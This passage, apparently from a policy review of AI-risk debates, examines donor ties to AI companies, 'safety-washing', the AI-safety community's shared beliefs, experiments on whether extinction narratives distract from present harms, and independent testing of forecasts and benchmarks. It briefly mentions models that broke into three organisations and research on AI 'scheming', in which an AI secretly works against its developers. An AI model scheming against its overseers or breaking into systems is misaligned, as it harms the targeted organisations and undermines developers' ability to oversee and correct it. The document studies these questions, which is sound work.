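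Some donors also have ties to the companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Salon (2024) makes the broader charge that people who warn of extinction helped found the leading AI companies, funded them early, popularised the idea of general AI and went to work for them. The history largely supports this. It doesn't show that the warnings were insincere, because someone who expects dangerous AI anyway may want careful people to build it first. But an investor who reasons this way also makes money if the company grows, and may not notice when profit becomes the main motive.

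Other critics think the companies use alarm as advertising, since a product that might endanger the world must be very powerful. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for executives who warn of catastrophe, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology before someone worse does. Flux, an online magazine, asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that pointing to a hypothetical threat is easier for the companies than dealing with the harm they already cause.

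However, warnings can be used against the companies that issue them, as California's attorney general is now doing to OpenAI in court. Companies also seem reluctant to publish bad news about their own work. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher at OpenAI said it was much easier to make claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides.

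These accounts are consistent if general warnings about the future help a company and specific findings about its current products hurt it. An official could then reasonably give little weight to a chief executive's remark that AI might end civilisation, and a lot of weight to Anthropic's admission that its models broke into three organisations.

### How a community comes to agree

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study how people in AI safety form their beliefs. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine four places where it forms: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

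Each of these supports the others. In the paper's hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI's future. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading papers from the same forums. Others from the community join universities and policy organisations. An official who consults a company, a professor and a think tank may therefore hear the same ideas from all three.

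Much of this would also describe medicine or economics, where students read the standard texts, meet the same people for decades and compete for prizes. The study examines how the community spreads its beliefs, not whether they are true. Ahmed and colleagues say only that understanding the culture is crucial to evaluating its claims.

Shared assumptions do make agreement less informative, and a formula shows by how much. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation ρ, their average forecast is about as reliable as the average of

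n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts of the same quality. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five. Recruiting a thousand more people from the same forums would not raise it above five. The correlation of 0.2 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for forecasts of AI catastrophe, but even a modest correlation wipes out most of the benefit of a large survey.

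Outsiders can find such shared errors, and Transformer argues that AI safety has too few of them. Many researchers publish on the forum LessWrong instead of submitting to journals or conferences. They have a decent excuse, because peer review takes at least three months and much of it is poor. But friends, colleagues and partners often work in the same few buildings, and the ties extend to funders and government. The founder of the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, came from OpenAI, later joined the US government's AI testing centre and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such conflicts in good faith. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder, which makes its criticism more credible.)

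Transformer also cites a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. Researchers who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour, and researchers who fear rogue AI may do the same with models. The paper takes scheming seriously and calls for better experiments. Its criticism is useful because researchers can act on it, for instance by having people who don't know the hypothesis judge the model's behaviour.

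### Attention to present harms

Another charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* replies to the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) explains how the distraction might work. Everyone opposes human extinction, so the subject looks neutral, and the huge hypothetical numbers attract decision-makers. Present harms are harder to quantify and force politicians to take sides.

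Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, some read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, some read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated the risks. The table gives the change in ratings of *immediate* harms among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group.

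| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the distraction theory were right, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it was just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons. The effect did not reappear in the third and largest study. The only clearly significant change is +0.18, so if anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI in general. In every group of the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

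The experiments are good evidence about what the public worries about after reading a few headlines. They can't show whether AI risk pushes other subjects out of ministers' diaries or off newspapers' front pages, where limited space makes that possible. Testing that would require counting hearings, articles or grants over several years. Money given to AI risk research might not have gone to work on AI's present harms otherwise. Effective altruists first became known for buying malaria nets, so a donor who had never heard of AI risk might well have bought more nets and given nothing to research on biased hiring software.

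The results also weaken Sacks's claim that donors' money created the public's distrust of AI. He pointed to a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. But the two countries differ in many ways besides the activities of American charities. If a campaign about "Godlike" AI had created the distrust, we would expect Americans to fear mostly what the campaign warns of. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and jobs instead, and the experiments broadly support him.

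### When a motive matters

Adelstein also replies that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. That is correct, but a motive can still affect how much a warning is worth as evidence. The rule for updating a belief is

new odds = old odds × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real. An impartial researcher would warn of it 90% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, so her warning should raise a reader's estimate to 50%. A researcher whose job depends on alarm would warn 95% of the time if it is real and 60% of the time if it isn't, so his warning should raise the estimate only to 15%.

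If he would give the warning regardless of the facts, it is worthless as evidence and the chance stays at 10%. His motive can't turn the warning into evidence of safety. If he reports that there is no danger, the chance falls to 1.4%, almost as low as the 1.2% after the same report from the impartial researcher. People who speak against their own interest therefore deserve extra attention. The Manifold forecaster, for example, argues that forecasting isn't useful, despite standing to gain status if others thought it was.

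The same discount applies to optimists. Sacks comes from a venture capital firm, and venture capitalists profit when technology companies grow. His argument that regulation would help China win the AI race is a forecast with no better track record than forecasts of catastrophe, and an investor's estimate of what AI will earn in ten years is also a forecast. A government that rejected every analysis from an interested party would have few left from either side.

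Motives matter much less when other people can check the work. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a capability test, and forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a year or two (*AI 2027* turned out to predict progress too early, and most other forecasts too late). Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a few elections would expose forecasters who favoured incumbents, but nothing similar can expose a bias in forecasts of extinction. They add that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. An official should therefore ask about funding and friendships mainly when someone offers a probability of catastrophe, and concentrate on methods when someone offers a measurement.

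### Forecasts that change the future

Moore's law is an example of reflexivity, in which a forecast affects the events it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a future co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised this to every two years. The American semiconductor industry built its technology plans around the trend, so that companies, investors and governments could work towards the same dates. A maker of chip-making machines could develop the next generation knowing when its customers would want it. Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

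If forecasts of imminent general AI work as forecasts of faster chips did, people who publish them as a warning may speed up what they fear. Investors who believe the forecast put in more money, and each company hurries because it expects its rivals to hurry. In the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes a community that keeps renewing its own sense of urgency, much of which comes from fear that China will build general AI first. Fear of China also made Vice President Vance hesitate over a pause in AI development.

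The worry that forecasts of powerful AI help AI companies attract investment was probably more justified 15 years ago than it is now. The companies had no products then, so they had little except predictions to offer investors. By 2026 they had enormous revenue, and another forecast from a non-profit adds little to what investors can read in the accounts. Such forecasts could still have a large effect on governments, because officials who expect AI to give a decisive military advantage within three years have a reason to race to build it. But if forecasters kept quiet, the public would hear mostly from the companies, which have their own reasons to say that powerful AI is close.

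A forecast of harm may prevent that harm. If forecasters give a 30% chance of an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, and the operators fix their systems in response, there may be no attack and the forecasters will look like alarmists. They can protect themselves by making the forecast conditional, such as "30% if the operators change nothing".

### Outside tests of influential models

Sarma and colleagues worry that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and so may make the same mistakes. They give two examples of why independence matters. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of the Llama 4 Maverick model that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially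 from the one Meta released.

A single person or team usually builds each forecasting model, and few others try to reproduce the results, look for errors in the code or test different assumptions. A single blogger, titotal, did much of this in a critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model. Sarma and colleagues want influential models to get the kind of scrutiny that climate and economic models receive. Testers would challenge the main assumptions, publish how much the answer depends on each and compare predictions with results as they come in. They also want these testers to work in universities, government, civil society and international bodies, and forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

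RAND's own report shows how hard it is to be fully independent. It was funded by RAND's operating income and by philanthropic donors, who RAND says have no influence over its findings. The language models that drafted it, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, are products of three companies whose progress the report assesses. The three models learned from much the same writing about AI and may repeat its assumptions, which human checkers could miss if they share them. This is a more realistic concern than the companies slanting the text on purpose, which is unlikely. RAND disclosed its funding and its use of the models, and it thanks people on both sides of the dispute for their comments, including Kokotajlo and Narayanan.

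If Coefficient Giving pays the testers, they will be independent of the AI companies but will share a funder with many of the people whose work they test. Its money does come from more sources than before. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. Sarma and colleagues also suggest public bodies such as the National Science Foundation, but those answer to administrations with strong views on AI. A mixture of funders would be safer, especially if it included some who expect the model to fail the test.
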